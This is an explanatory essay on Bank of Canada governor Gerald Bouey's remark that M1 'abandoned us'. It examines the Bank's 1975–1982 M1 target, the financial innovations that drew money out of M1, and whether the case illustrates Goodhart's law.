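# Gerald Bouey's remark that the monetary aggregates "abandoned us" and Goodhart's law

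## What Bouey said and the policy he was describing

Gerald Bouey, governor of Canada's central bank, the Bank of Canada, from 1973 to 1987, said, "We did not abandon M1, M1 abandoned us." M1 is a monetary aggregate, a total of some kinds of money that the public holds. From 1975 to 1982 the Bank tried to bring inflation down by slowing the growth of M1. It dropped its M1 target after M1 stopped moving predictably with spending and interest rates. Economists now quote Bouey's remark to illustrate Goodhart's law, the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 statement that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

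### The remark and its date

The best evidence for the wording comes from two senior officials of the Bank. Gordon Thiessen quotes the line exactly as above in *Can a Bank Change?* (2000), a lecture he gave while governor. Charles Freedman gives the same words in *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy in the Twenty-First Century*, written when he was a deputy governor. Both cite a hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance, Trade and Economic Affairs on 28 March 1983 (Minutes No. 134, page 12). The two sources are not fully independent, since Freedman thanks Thiessen for comments on an earlier draft. The digital archive Canadiana, under *House of Commons Committees, 32nd Parliament, 1st Session*, lists a volume of the committee's proceedings, No. 118 to No. 144, that should contain the hearing, but no readable copy of the transcript was found. The wording therefore rests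 on the two citations, and it is unclear what question, if any, Bouey was answering.

The popular version of the remark refers to "monetary aggregates" instead of M1. Mishkin (2006), in *Inflation Targeting*, quotes Bouey as saying "We didn't abandon monetary aggregates, they abandoned us", and gives no source. A search found no earlier printed use of the plural wording, though there may well be one. People also kept using the M1 wording. Mark Carney, a later governor, used it in a speech for the Bank's 75th anniversary, according to Central Banking's *We know better now*. Robson and Kronick also use it in *Money Growth in Canada is Ominously Weak*, where they connect the line to the adage that a measure stops being a good target once policymakers start to target it. They date the remark to the late 1980s, several years after the hearing.

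Bouey's sentence is about M1, the one aggregate the Bank had targeted. Changing "M1" to "monetary aggregates" makes it a judgment on all the aggregates, which wasn't his stated position when the target ended.

The remark is often dated to 1982, the year the Bank dropped the target. Bouey spoke about M1 at least three times that autumn. On 5 September he gave the Per Jacobsson Lecture, an annual lecture on international finance, in Toronto. In that lecture, *Monetary Policy* (1982), he conceded that the relationship between M1, spending and interest rates had turned out less stable than it looked in the mid-1970s. The Bank still had a target, but he described its use as "considerably qualified" and said the Bank relied a good deal on other information.

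Bouey made the announcement on 29 November in *Recovering from Inflation* (1982), a speech to the Canadian Club of Toronto that was mostly about inflation. He called the subject a "rather technical matter" and explained that M1 had been a less reliable guide for more than a year because changes in banking practices were moving money out of it. As a result, he said, "the Bank no longer has a target range for it".

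Some listeners took this for a change of policy, which Bouey (1982) sought to correct on 8 December in a statement prepared for the Senate's finance committee. He said the Bank had not used M1 as a guide for over a year. It had delayed saying so because it hoped to adjust the target for shifts of money out of M1, as it had done before, but this time the shifts were too large and were still going on. The Bank had dropped the target "solely for these technical reasons" and had not changed its mind about whether money supply targets were desirable in principle. It was still looking for ways to use other aggregates.

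None of these three prepared texts contains the "abandoned us" line. Bouey may have said it in 1982 in conversation or in reply to a question, but the only dated citation is to the hearing of March 1983, four months after the announcement. People probably date the quotation to 1982 because the announcement was made that year.

Read next to the December statement, Bouey was mainly claiming that M1 stopped giving good signals before the Bank stopped following it, and that the Bank announced only later that the target was gone. He was also placing responsibility on the aggregates, which was convenient because he had set the target. Mishkin reports a rival interpretation, that monetary targeting failed in Canada, Britain and the United States because the central banks never pursued their targets seriously enough to give them a chance.

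### M1, money demand and the intermediate target

In Canada at the time, M1 consisted of currency plus the public's demand deposits, which holders could draw on at any moment, for instance by writing a cheque, at chartered banks, the country's main commercial banks. People hold this money to make payments, so they need more of it when they spend more. But currency earns no interest and ordinary chequing balances earned little or none, so holding M1 meant giving up a return elsewhere. When interest rates rise, households and firms try to get by with less.

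Money demand is how much money people and firms choose to hold at given levels of spending, prices and interest rates. A simple way to write it is:

M = k(r) × PY

M is the amount of M1 people want to hold. P is the price level and Y is the quantity of goods and services the economy produces, so PY is total spending in dollars. The term k is the share of that spending which people hold as M1. It depends on the short-term interest rate r, and falls as r rises. (Economists often work with velocity, PY/M, which is 1/k.)

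The formula helps clarify a point that Bouey took care to explain in September 1975, three weeks after the Bank had raised its lending rate from 8¼ to 9 per cent. Bouey (1975) told the Canadian Chamber of Commerce that the Bank could not control the demand for money, and so could not control money growth while also holding interest rates at a fixed level. Over a few weeks PY is more or less given, so M can shrink only if k falls, which requires r to rise.

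A central bank can move short-term interest rates quickly, but the inflation it wants to control responds late and also depends on many other things. In the meantime, the bank steers an intermediate target, a quantity it thinks leads to the final goal. As Ireland (2013) describes the idea, central bankers hope that keeping this quantity on track will help them reach that goal more reliably. In Canada, the instrument was the short-term interest rate, the intermediate target was M1, and the goal was low inflation.

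Suppose spending starts to grow faster than the Bank intended. PY rises, people need more M1 for their payments, and M1 climbs above its target. The Bank then restricts the cash available to the banking system. In a speech in Saint John, New Brunswick, in November 1975, Bouey (1975) explained that slowing the money supply this way must raise short-term rates, at least for a while. The higher rates lower k fairly soon, as people move idle balances into something that pays interest, and this brings M1 back towards its target. The purpose of the policy is their slower effect, which is to discourage borrowing so that spending slows and, after a further delay, inflation does too.

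Interest rates therefore remained the Bank's policy instrument, and Bouey called them the "cutting edge" of policy in the 1982 lecture. The Bank never used M1 as an instrument, only to help judge what level of interest rates was appropriate.

To see what M1 could tell the Bank about inflation, it helps to put the formula in growth rates. For small changes,

growth of M ≈ growth of k + inflation + growth of Y.

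Bouey's arithmetic in Saint John matches the equation with zero inflation and a constant k. Canadian output had grown by about 5 per cent a year over the long term, so a stable price level would eventually require M1 to grow no faster than that. With the same output growth and a constant k, M1 growth of 10 per cent corresponds to inflation of about 5 per cent, and M1 growth of 15 per cent to inflation of about 10 per cent.

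k doesn't actually have to stand still. If it falls by a known amount whenever interest rates rise by a point, the Bank can allow for that. What the Bank needs is for k(r) to be predictable. An example with invented numbers shows why. Total spending is $200 billion, k is 10 per cent, and M1 is $20 billion. A year later interest rates are unchanged and M1 is $21 billion.

- If k is still 10 per cent, spending has risen to $210 billion, or by 5 per cent. With output growing at its usual 5 per cent there is no inflation, and no need for higher interest rates.
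- If the banks have meanwhile brought out a new kind of account that draws money out of M1, k may have dropped to about 9.1 per cent. Spending is then about $230 billion, a rise of 15 per cent, and the Bank should be raising interest rates hard.

The M1 figure is the same in both cases, so the Bank cannot use it to tell which case it is in, and by the time other statistics settle the matter, the decision on interest rates is long past. Bouey said in the September 1982 lecture that there were periods when the Bank knew M1 was misleading but could not reliably estimate the size of the shift until much later. According to Mishkin, targeting an aggregate works only if the aggregate has a strong and reliable relationship with the goal variable.

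### Why the Bank wanted a target in 1975

Inflation in Canada had passed 10 per cent. New wage settlements were running at around 18 per cent a year, according to Bouey's September 1975 speech, even though unemployment had risen and industry had spare capacity. M1 had grown at an average of 15 per cent a year in the two years to mid-1973 and about 10 per cent in the two years after that. In the summer of 1975, its growth exceeded 20 per cent.

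When the Bank looked back over the years when inflation took off, it found that M1 had accelerated well before prices did. Bouey later recalled that a policy of steadying M1 would apparently have reduced the build-up of inflation. Freedman mentions the large academic literature on money's role in causing inflation, which gave central banks "a degree of comfort" in trying something new. The United States and Germany had also adopted money targets shortly before.

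Interest rates alone had been a poor guide. The Bank had raised its rate in April 1973, with unemployment at 5.9 per cent, and rates then went very high by the standards of the time. It became clear only later that they had not risen fast enough, because inflation and people's expectations of it were rising so quickly. In his Saint John speech, Bouey gave the example of someone who saves $100 at 10 per cent and has $110 after a year. If a dollar then buys only what 90 cents buys today, the $110 is worth $99 in today's money. A 10 per cent interest rate, which sounds tight, may therefore leave the saver worse off and the borrower better off. The growth of M1 offered a check, since rapid growth would suggest that rates were too low, however high they looked.

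Monetary policy works with long lags, so a central bank that sets interest rates by forecast has to know where the economy will be a year or more ahead. The Bank's econometric models had become more sophisticated, but by Bouey's account they had done little to help it cope with the outbreak of inflation. Following the trend of a monetary aggregate was attractive because it required fewer judgements about the near future.

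Bouey also had a political reason for publishing targets, which gave his 1982 lecture its subtitle, "Finding a Place to Stand". Central bankers face constant pressure for easier money and lower interest rates, in almost any state of the economy. Bouey remarked that he had been far more successful at persuading people that policy should have been tighter in the past than that it should be tight now. A published target gives the bank something to point to when it faces this pressure. In Saint John in 1975, he had similarly said that if the public supported a target, a central bank could more readily "stick to its guns" when interest rates or the exchange rate became uncomfortable. The Bank also hoped that people who knew the target would expect lower inflation and set their wages and prices accordingly.

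Bouey thought the targets had at least been useful politically. Even in September 1982, when M1 was already proving unreliable, he had no doubt that without guidelines for money growth, central banks would have raised interest rates later than they did, and perhaps not by enough.

Bouey was cautious about the commitment in 1975. He told the Saint John audience that for the time being M1 growth below 10 per cent a year would be too low and 15 per cent too high. The rate would have to come down gradually, he said, because a sudden cut would hit output and jobs much harder than prices. Critics wanted a more exact number. Bouey replied that central bankers did not yet know how far they could rely on any one indicator, and that the Bank would treat its targets as tentative.

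In his Annual Report for 1975, Bouey warned more specifically that M1 would be useful only as long as the public's "holdings of transactions balances per dollar of income" (the ratio k) followed a reasonably predictable pattern. The likely sources of trouble, he wrote, were new payments technology and changes in the kinds of accounts that banks and their competitors offered. He read the warning about M1 back to the senators in December 1982.

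## How the M1 target worked and how it failed

The Bank picked M1 because it seemed to track spending better than the alternatives did. Bouey reported in the Bank's *Annual report of the Governor to the Minister of Finance* (1976) that M1 had averaged close to 11 per cent of national expenditure since the start of the 1970s. Other things being equal, the public had increased its M1 holdings by about 1 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in spending. In the notation above, k was about 0.11 and drifted down very slowly, if at all.

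Broader aggregates, which also count savings and time deposits, had tracked spending about as well as M1 until the 1967 revision of the Bank Act. After that, banks had much more freedom over the interest they paid on these deposits, and savers had more places to put their money. By 1975, competition for deposits had made the broad aggregates poor guides to spending, but not M1. M1 was never a complete measure of the money people used for payments, though, because it left out the interest-bearing savings accounts on which Canadians could already write cheques.

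### The control loop

The Bank's first target range was M1 growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, measured from the average level in the second quarter of 1975. If M1 averaged 100 in that quarter, it should have been between 110 and 115 a year later. The Bank compared actual M1 with these limits and looked at the trend over several months, because single months were too noisy. For example, a postal strike in late 1975 inflated M1 for nearly three months, and the Bank ignored the distortion.

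When M1 ran too high, the Bank restricted cash to push up short-term interest rates. Banks that were short of cash sold short-term securities and bid harder for term deposits, as George Freeman (not Charles Freedman) describes in *Recent Developments in Canadian Monetary Policy* (1978). The Bank could use estimated money demand equations to judge how far rates had to rise to bring M1 back on track, but these needed a fairly reliable forecast of national income. One attraction of the target had been less reliance on forecasts, which it only partly achieved.

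The loop got its first real test in 1976. M1 had run at or above the top of the range for some months, and the Bank kept short-term rates far above American ones for close to a year. M1 growth then dropped sharply to below the range, which the Bank had just lowered. It was unclear at the time whether spending was slowing or people were changing how they held their money. After some hesitation the Bank lowered rates, and by mid-1977 M1 growth was back in range. Freeman, writing soon afterwards, thought M1 had given useful information, since spending had weakened. But according to the Bank of Canada's *Annual report of the Governor to the Minister of Finance* (1983), changes in banking arrangements also disturbed M1 in 1976–77. Part of the shortfall therefore probably had nothing to do with spending.

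The Bank lowered its M1 target range in August 1976 and again in October 1977. By the start of 1980 the range was 5 to 9 per cent, measured from the second quarter of 1979. In February 1981 the Bank cut it to 4 to 8 per cent, measured from the three months centred on September 1980 (Bank of Canada, *Annual report of the Governor to the Minister of Finance*, 1981).

Each new range needed a new starting point. Suppose M1 grows by 13 per cent when the upper limit is 9. If the central bank starts the next range from M1's actual level, the extra money stays in the economy. Economists call this base drift, and the US Federal Reserve drew a lot of criticism for it. Freedman explains that the Bank of Canada mostly avoided it by moving the base when M1 was near the centre of its band, on average about every thirteen months. Occasionally the Bank deliberately chose a base away from the centre to allow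 for a shift in money demand.

### M1 slowed, and inflation came back

M1 growth did come down. Quarterly figures in *Monetary Aggregates and Their Components*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, imply that M1 grew by 9.0 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 1978, 7.0 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 1979 and 5.4 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 1980.

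For a while inflation fell too. Excluding food and energy, it fell from about 9 per cent in the second half of 1975 to about 5½ per cent in mid-1978, according to Freedman (2005), in *Reflections on October 6, 1979, and Its Aftermath*. It's hard to say how much of this fall the M1 target caused, because the government also controlled wages and prices from 1976 through 1978. Inflation then climbed back to about 8 per cent by mid-1979, while M1 growth was still slowing. In 1980, overall inflation was not significantly lower than in 1975.

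Officials at the time mostly blamed special factors, such as the end of the controls and the jump in oil prices after the revolution in Iran. Bouey added in his reports that foreign currencies had become about 20 per cent more expensive since 1975, and that productivity had stopped growing, so the economy reached capacity sooner than anyone expected. In the Bank of Canada's *Annual report of the Governor to the Minister of Finance* (1980), he wrote that the disappointing progress did not show the gradualist policy was wrong, but a year later he thought that a faster reduction in M1 growth between 1975 and 1977 would have been better.

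Oil and the exchange rate help explain where the inflationary pressure came from, but not why the policy of restraining M1 did not contain more of it. In 1980 total spending rose by about 11 per cent and average M1 by about 8 per cent, so k fell by about 3 per cent, meaning that the public was financing more spending with each dollar of M1.

Freedman argues that M1 was too sensitive to interest rates. For example, suppose inflation rises from 6 to 10 per cent while the short-term interest rate is 9 per cent, and each extra point on the interest rate cuts demand for M1 by 2 per cent. After a year, prices are about 4 per cent higher than the Bank planned for, so demand for M1 is about 4 per cent above the target path. The Bank then needs to raise the rate by only 2 points, to 11 per cent, to put M1 back on target.

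The real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation, has dropped from 3 to 1 per cent. Borrowing has become cheaper in real terms even though inflation has risen and M1 is exactly on target.

More generally, if inflation rises by Δπ points and each point on the interest rate cuts M1 demand by s per cent, the change in the real rate after one year is

Δπ/s − Δπ.

With Δπ = 4 and s = 2, this is −2. With s = 1 the real rate doesn't change, and with s = ½ it rises by 4 points. The target therefore tightens policy within the year only if s is below 1. (Freedman compares this to the Taylor principle, a later rule of thumb that interest rates should rise by more than inflation does.)

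Holding M1 to its target does eventually tighten policy. If inflation stays at 10 per cent for a second year, M1 demand is about 8 per cent above the path, and the interest rate has to be 4 points higher than at the start, which only returns the real rate to 3 per cent. The real rate doesn't rise above its original level until the third year. This is consistent with Freedman's point that inflationary pressure could take a long time to reverse even with M1 on its target path. The Bank could have raised rates by more, but that would have pushed M1 below target, and the Bank would have had to explain why it was deliberately missing its own target.

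M1's interest sensitivity was also one of the reasons the Bank had chosen it. Freeman says the Bank asked whether an aggregate had a stable relationship with national income, whether the Bank could control it in the short run, and whether controlling it would require sensible movements in interest rates. M1 did well on the second criterion because the public held less of it when rates rose, and on the third because the necessary rate movements were not too sharp. But the same sensitivity meant that controlling M1 did little to restrain spending. The Bank may not have known in 1975 how serious this was, since its estimates of the sensitivity rose as its economists re-estimated their equations during the targeting years.

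The Bank didn't follow M1 mechanically, which limited the damage. It checked M1 against other evidence from the start, and Bouey later denied that the target had ever been "some sort of automatic pilot". The most important check was the exchange rate. When the Canadian dollar falls, import prices rise quickly, but the demand for M1 rises only after the higher prices have spread through the economy, so a central bank that waits for M1 will react too late.

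American interest rates rose steeply and became very volatile after the Federal Reserve changed its procedures in October 1979. The Bank let Canadian rates move in the same direction, though by less in 1980, to limit the fall in the Canadian dollar. This sometimes pushed M1 below its target range or kept it there longer. In Freedman's account, M1 effectively lost its central role for a good part of 1979–82, and it took the very tight policies of those years to bring inflation down. The M1 target therefore should not get credit for the later decline in inflation to about 4 per cent.

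### How money moved out of M1

Rising interest rates lowered k, and so did new bank services that let people hold less M1 at any given interest rate. The Bank of Canada attributed these services to the combination of inflation, high interest rates, computer technology and competition between financial institutions.

For firms, the main change was in cash management. A company with branches across the country might have a current account (a business chequing account) in each city, with a cushion in each account. Banks began to consolidate these balances daily, which let the company keep a smaller total cushion because a surplus in Calgary could cover a shortage in Halifax. In some cases the bank also moved whatever was left at the end of the day into an interest-earning account overnight, or used it to pay down the company's loan. Some firms ended up with no balance that would count in M1.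 Others left their money in current accounts but negotiated interest on it or lower service charges, so the balances that remained in M1 were changing in character too.

Households got two new kinds of account. Until 1979, a standard savings account paid interest on the lowest balance of the month. Someone who had $2,000 in the account for three weeks and $200 in the last week earned interest on only $200. Late in 1979, banks introduced the daily-interest savings account, which paid interest on each day's closing balance. Households could now gain by moving money out of a chequing account even for a few days.

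The second account combined chequing with savings. Holders could write cheques on it and earn a market rate of interest on balances above a minimum, typically $1,000 or $2,000. Smaller institutions offered it first, and the major banks followed in late 1981 and early 1982. A customer who opened one had little reason to keep an ordinary chequing account. Closing the old account reduced M1, although the customer still had just as much money available for payments.

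Freedman estimates that the new services cut the demand for M1 by about 15 per cent in the early 1980s. In a later Bank of Canada paper, *Measuring Transactions Money in a World of Financial Innovation*, Aubry and Nott estimate a cut of about 30 per cent, or $14 billion. Their estimate covers the whole period of innovation, from 1978 to 1986, and the Bank dropped the target roughly halfway through it. Interest rates can't explain the decline over that period, because the 90-day rate averaged 9 per cent in both 1978 and 1986.

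The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction. Aubry and Nott cite an estimate by Hendry of only 10 to 15 per cent, which assumes that the shift was over by 1981, and report that a simple equation of their own gives 45 per cent. (That equation is in logarithms. A coefficient of −0.45 normally means a fall of about 36 per cent, since e^−0.45 ≈ 0.64, so the highest estimate is probably less extreme than it looks.)

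Their breakdown also suggests that firms mattered more than households. About $9 billion moved out of business current accounts, compared with $2.5 billion from personal chequing accounts.

To see what a 15 per cent fall does to the target, suppose that M1 grows by 6 per cent, the middle of the 1981 range, and interest rates don't change. Spending is M/k, so it can grow by a factor of

1.06 / 0.85 ≈ 1.25,

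or about 25 per cent. With k constant, it would have grown by 6 per cent. If the fall in k takes three years and M1 grows by 6 per cent in each of them, spending can grow by about 12 per cent a year, which is still twice what M1 suggests.

FRED data show that M1 fell by about 1.5 per cent between the last quarters of 1980 and 1981. High interest rates probably explain some of the weakness, but the Bank also concluded that the new services were making M1 understate monetary growth. Taken at face value, M1 was well below its target, which would have required the Bank to cut interest rates while inflation was still high.

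### Why the Bank could not repair the target

Bouey's 1975 warning about payments technology and new accounts proved accurate. The Bank also knew how to deal with such a change. If k falls once, by a known 5 per cent, the Bank can lower the whole target path by 5 per cent and carry on. It had adjusted later ranges in this way for the disturbances of 1976–77 and 1980.

The shift of the early 1980s was harder to deal with because it was larger and still under way. At first the Bank also had trouble measuring M1, because banks were struggling with their statistical reporting after another revision of the Bank Act. The more serious problem was that nobody could predict how quickly banks would extend the new services or customers would take them up.

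Suppose the Bank wants spending to grow by 10 per cent, and k might fall by anything from 3 to 8 per cent over the coming year. The right growth rate for M1 is then somewhere between about 1 and 7 per cent. That is a wider spread than the 4-point range the Bank was using, before allowing for any other source of error. (These numbers are invented too.)

The Bank couldn't determine the size of the shift soon enough from its other evidence, and the task got no easier in 1982. Interest rates fell sharply in the second half of the year, so people gave up less interest by holding M1. They rebuilt their balances even as the new services continued to draw money out of M1.

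The other option was to widen the definition to include the accounts the money had gone to. The Bank tried this with an aggregate it called M1A, which added daily-interest chequing accounts and businesses' notice deposits to M1. A transfer from an ordinary chequing account to a daily-interest one would then leave the total unchanged.

M1A had faults of its own, which the Bank of Canada set out in early 1983. It could not correct for firms needing less money, because their balances had shrunk instead of moving somewhere the Bank could count them. Some payment balances had moved into instruments that M1A still excluded. Accounts that combined chequing with savings held a good deal of money that people had no plans to spend, and M1A counted all of it. The Bank judged that it would be premature to set a target for M1A.

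This caution proved justified. Aubry and Nott find that M1A stayed fairly close to its historical relationship with spending from 1980 to 1982. After mid-1983, banks began to pay rates on large daily-interest chequing balances comparable to those on short fixed-term deposits, and people moved their savings into these accounts. M1A then grew faster than spending and interest rates could explain. It eventually shifted by significantly more than M1 had, even though the Bank never adopted it as a target.

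## Whether the Canadian case fits Goodhart's law

M1A's failure weakens Bouey's remark as an illustration of Goodhart's law. The law is about regularities that someone tries to use for control, and the Bank never tried to control M1A. The law might still apply to M1, depending on what Goodhart claimed and why M1 stopped tracking spending.

### What Goodhart said in 1975

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, mentioned the law as an aside in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper on British monetary policy. He gave the paper at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. According to *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* (2025), a blog post that cites a 2003 paper by Chrystal and Mizen, the sentence began "Ignoring Goodhart's law". In Goodhart's words, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

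Goodhart was thinking of a regularity in the demand for money. Around 1970, Bank of England economists estimated equations that seemed to show a stable relationship between money, income and interest rates in Britain. If the equations held, the authorities could control the money stock through interest rates alone. In 1971 they removed the ceilings on bank lending and left banks free to compete for deposits. The broad money stock then grew by roughly a quarter a year in 1972 and 1973, much faster than the equations implied. Raising interest rates did little to slow it, because banks now raised the rates they paid on deposits as well.

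In Britain, people held more broad money than the old relationship implied, while in Canada they later held less M1. Goodhart's sentence covers both, since it doesn't specify a direction.

Goodhart later wrote in *Goodhart's law*, an encyclopedia entry reposted by a blog on central banking, that he meant the law as a humorous throwaway line and based it on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis. The entry is probably from the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking*. The London School of Economics lists the current version as Goodhart (2025), *Goodhart's law*, on pages 224–225 of the second edition, though the reposted wording may come from the first. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart said that he is better known for the law than for his serious articles.

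Goodhart observed that countries had picked whichever monetary aggregate had the most stable relationship with national income up to that point, and that by 1975 the relationship had often broken down. Some deterioration was to be expected after an oil shock and a property boom and bust, but he was struck that the relationship seemed to have broken down most for the chosen aggregates. He illustrates this with a line that he knows only as a saying attributed to Bouey: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

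That is a loose version of the remark, and its position in the entry is misleading. The next sentence begins "It was that observation that led me" to the law, so a quick reader could conclude that Bouey inspired it. He can't have, because the Bank of Canada announced its M1 target in the autumn of 1975, after the Sydney conference, and the only dated citation for Bouey's line is from 1983. The Canadian case came later, and people have applied the law to it.

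The entry also simplifies the British history. Britain did not publish a money target until 1976, so the 1975 observation must partly concern aggregates that officials watched or steered without a public commitment.

### The Lucas critique and Strathern's wording

People often treat Goodhart's law as a short version of the Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert E. Lucas published in 1976. Lucas argued that people adjust their behaviour to the policy they expect, so a statistical relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

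For example, suppose short-term interest rates rise to 10 per cent. A company that expects them to fall back within months may leave its cash in chequing accounts, because reorganising its accounts costs too much. If it expects 10 per cent to last for years, it pays to reorganise them and holds less M1 from then on. So k differs between the two cases even though the interest rate is the same, and nobody could have learned this from past data in which high rates were always brief.

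Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, considers Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique, which leaves economists a remedy in modelling how rational people would respond to the new policy. Steele also quotes Goodhart making a more careful and much weaker claim than that statistical relationships tend to collapse. Goodhart said these relationships depended on the policy aims of their time, so there would be "no guarantee of their exact continuation" if those aims changed.

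Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is somewhat more general, because the authorities can change their behaviour too. Once they have set a target, they may want to show that they have met it and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so. There is little sign of this in Canada. In 1981 the Bank could have presented the weakness of M1 as proof that it had monetary growth under control. Instead it concluded that the figure was misleading, although it was slow to say so publicly.

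For the Canadian case, the main difference between Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique is that Goodhart's law applies only if the relationship breaks because someone is using it for control. Under the Lucas critique, any lasting change in policy can alter money demand, including a decision to keep interest rates high to protect the currency.

The most familiar version of the law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) traces the wording from Goodhart's book *Monetary Theory and Practice* through Keith Hoskin's 1996 chapter on accountability to Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities.

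Goodhart's original wording describes the Canadian case better than Strathern's version, which drops "tend to" and changes the subject from a relationship to a measure. In a university audit, the people who produce the figures are also judged by them, so they have a reason to improve the figures themselves. Canadian households and firms had no stake in whether M1 met its target. They moved their money to earn interest. Apart from some reporting problems, M1 still accurately counted currency and demand deposits, but it no longer indicated how fast spending was growing.

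### The regularity and its use

Canadian data did show a regularity that the Bank could exploit. The most detailed evidence is in Robert F. Lucas's *Financial Innovation and the Control of Monetary Aggregates* (1983). Lucas (a University of Saskatchewan economist, not the Lucas of the Lucas critique) fitted a standard money demand equation to quarterly Canadian data from 1956 to early 1976, and it tracked M1 with a typical error of about 1 per cent. Velocity rose over those two decades by about 0.5 per cent a quarter, after allowing for interest rates, but the rise was steady, so the Bank could take it into account.

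Whether the relationship was stable enough to guide policy is less clear. Laidler (2007), in *Successes and Failures of Monetary Policy since the 1950s*, points out that Milton Friedman's well-known evidence for stable money demand used averages over whole business cycles, whereas a central bank needs stability from quarter to quarter. Statisticians had also defined the aggregates knowing how banking had already changed, while policymakers could not know how it would change next. Some of the later "collapse" may therefore have been the discovery that the relationship was never as reliable as it looked.

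The Bank also used the relationship for control, at least in the early years. According to Robert F. Lucas's figures, M1 growth fell from an average of 13.1 per cent a year in the five years before the target to 4.6 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 1980. But M1 was never the Bank's only guide, and it lost much of its influence after 1979, when American interest rates and the exchange rate became more pressing concerns. So the largest shift in money demand, in the early 1980s, came when the Bank was putting less pressure on the relationship than before.

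### Did the target cause the break?

The case for causation is that the Bank steered M1 by raising interest rates, which made M1 more expensive to hold. Firms and households then had more reason to look for substitutes, and banks had more reason to offer them. Laidler gives a similar explanation for Canada and Britain, where he thinks financial institutions responded to the tightening of policy itself.

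Robert F. Lucas set out to test a version of Goodhart's law that he attributes to the economist Nicholas Kaldor. In this version, if a central bank restricts the growth of one kind of money, people switch to another, and the velocity of the first rises. Canada looked like a better test than the United States because the Bank of Canada had actually slowed M1, the new services appeared inside the ordinary banks, and Canada had no legal limits on deposit interest that could have driven the innovation instead.

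Canadian banks could have paid interest on demand deposits, but the reserve requirement for these deposits was 8 percentage points higher than for time deposits. On $100 of demand deposits, a bank had to hold another $8 in reserves that earned nothing. At an interest rate of 15 per cent, this cost the bank $1.20 a year, so it was often better to make savings accounts easier to spend from.

When Robert F. Lucas applied his pre-1976 equation to later data, it overpredicted M1 in all 26 quarters from the second quarter of 1976 to the third quarter of 1982. The trend growth rate of velocity also rose, from 0.47 to 1.1 per cent a quarter.

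This shows that the relationship changed but not why. To get at the cause, he looked at the ratio of M1 to the banks' interest-bearing deposits, and added a measure of how much M1 had slowed:

S = average quarterly M1 growth over the last 20 quarters − average over the last 5 quarters

S is positive when M1 has recently grown more slowly than its five-year average. If banks and their customers respond to monetary restraint by moving money out of M1, a higher S should go with a lower ratio of M1 to other deposits. S had no statistically significant effect before 1976 but a large one from 1977 to 1982, with a coefficient of −6.25. This means that when M1 has been growing 1 percentage point a quarter more slowly than its five-year average (S = 0.01), the ratio is about 6 per cent lower than it would otherwise be.

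Including S also reduced the equation's typical error in the later period from 2.3 to 1.0 per cent, and made the estimate of people's willingness to switch between M1 and other deposits almost the same before and after the target. Robert F. Lucas concluded that the Bank's decision to target M1 had caused the rise in velocity.

The statistical fit is good, but the causal conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. S measures slow growth of M1, whatever the reason. If computers make cash management cheaper and companies move money out of M1, M1 growth slows, S rises, and the ratio of M1 to other deposits falls, even if the Bank has done nothing. The same happens if the Bank raises interest rates to support the currency. The weak result before 1976 counts somewhat against a purely mechanical link, but there was also less innovation to detect in those years. The later sample has only 21 quarters,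 and Robert F. Lucas chose the 20- and 5-quarter windows because they gave the best results.

The timing is also a problem for his account. The equation was already overpredicting M1 in the second quarter of 1976, about half a year after the Bank announced the target. He expects banks to wait until they are sure that restraint will last, and then to need time to develop new services. Half a year seems too short for both. More likely, banks were already developing some of the first cash management services before the target existed.

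The Bank listed inflation and high interest rates among the causes, but not the target. In his September 1982 lecture, Bouey ruled out deregulation because Canada had removed the relevant restrictions some time earlier. Laidler gives that earlier deregulation a role because it left Canadian banks free to innovate once they had a reason to. The two positions are compatible, since banks were free to offer new accounts by 1967 and their incentive to do so became much stronger later.

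Both sides of the argument cite high interest rates, so a lot depends on how much the M1 target raised them. Inflation of around 10 per cent would have kept rates high under almost any policy. And M1 was so sensitive to interest rates that, as Thiessen notes, the Bank needed only modest rate changes to keep M1 within its target band. This sensitivity made the target weak against inflation, but it also limited how much the target could increase the gain from moving money out of M1.

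In 1981, short-term rates came close to 20 per cent, although M1 was already below its target. The Bank was responding to American rates and a falling Canadian dollar. The high rates may have sped up financial innovation, but that effect is hard to attribute to the pursuit of the M1 target.

(How much innovation there was to explain in those years depends partly on the equation. Robert F. Lucas also tried a version in which very high interest rates reduce M1 by proportionally more. After the third quarter of 1980 it predicted too little M1 in six of eight quarters.)

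The strongest evidence for Goodhart's law comes from 1976, when the Bank kept interest rates high largely because of M1, and new banking arrangements then disturbed M1. The target may well have contributed to this shift, though the Bank could still adjust for it. The much larger shift that ended the target came when other considerations were driving interest rates up. So the target probably contributed something to its own failure, but the evidence doesn't show that M1 would have remained reliable if the Bank had never targeted it.

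Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion. American M1 demand became unstable after 1973, before the Federal Reserve published its targets, although it was already watching money growth internally. Germany and Switzerland kept their money targets for much longer, Switzerland until 1999. Laidler notes that regulation in both countries left less room for new kinds of deposit. Their central banks also started with lower inflation and applied the targets flexibly. The comparison can't isolate any one of these causes, but it suggests that targeting an aggregate is not enough on its own to destroy its usefulness.

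### Did the targeted aggregate fail more than the others?

Goodhart observed that the aggregates chosen as targets broke down most. If targeting caused the instability in Canada, M1 should have deteriorated more than the aggregates the Bank did not target. Thiessen, however, says the Bank tested alternative definitions of money and found them "equally unstable". He gives no figures, but M1A's later record supports him.

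The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Goodhart compares how far each relationship deteriorated, while Thiessen compares how reliable the aggregates were by the time the Bank was looking for a replacement. In 1975 M1 had a better record than the broad aggregates, which competition for deposits had already distorted. If all of them were equally unreliable by 1982, M1 had deteriorated the most.

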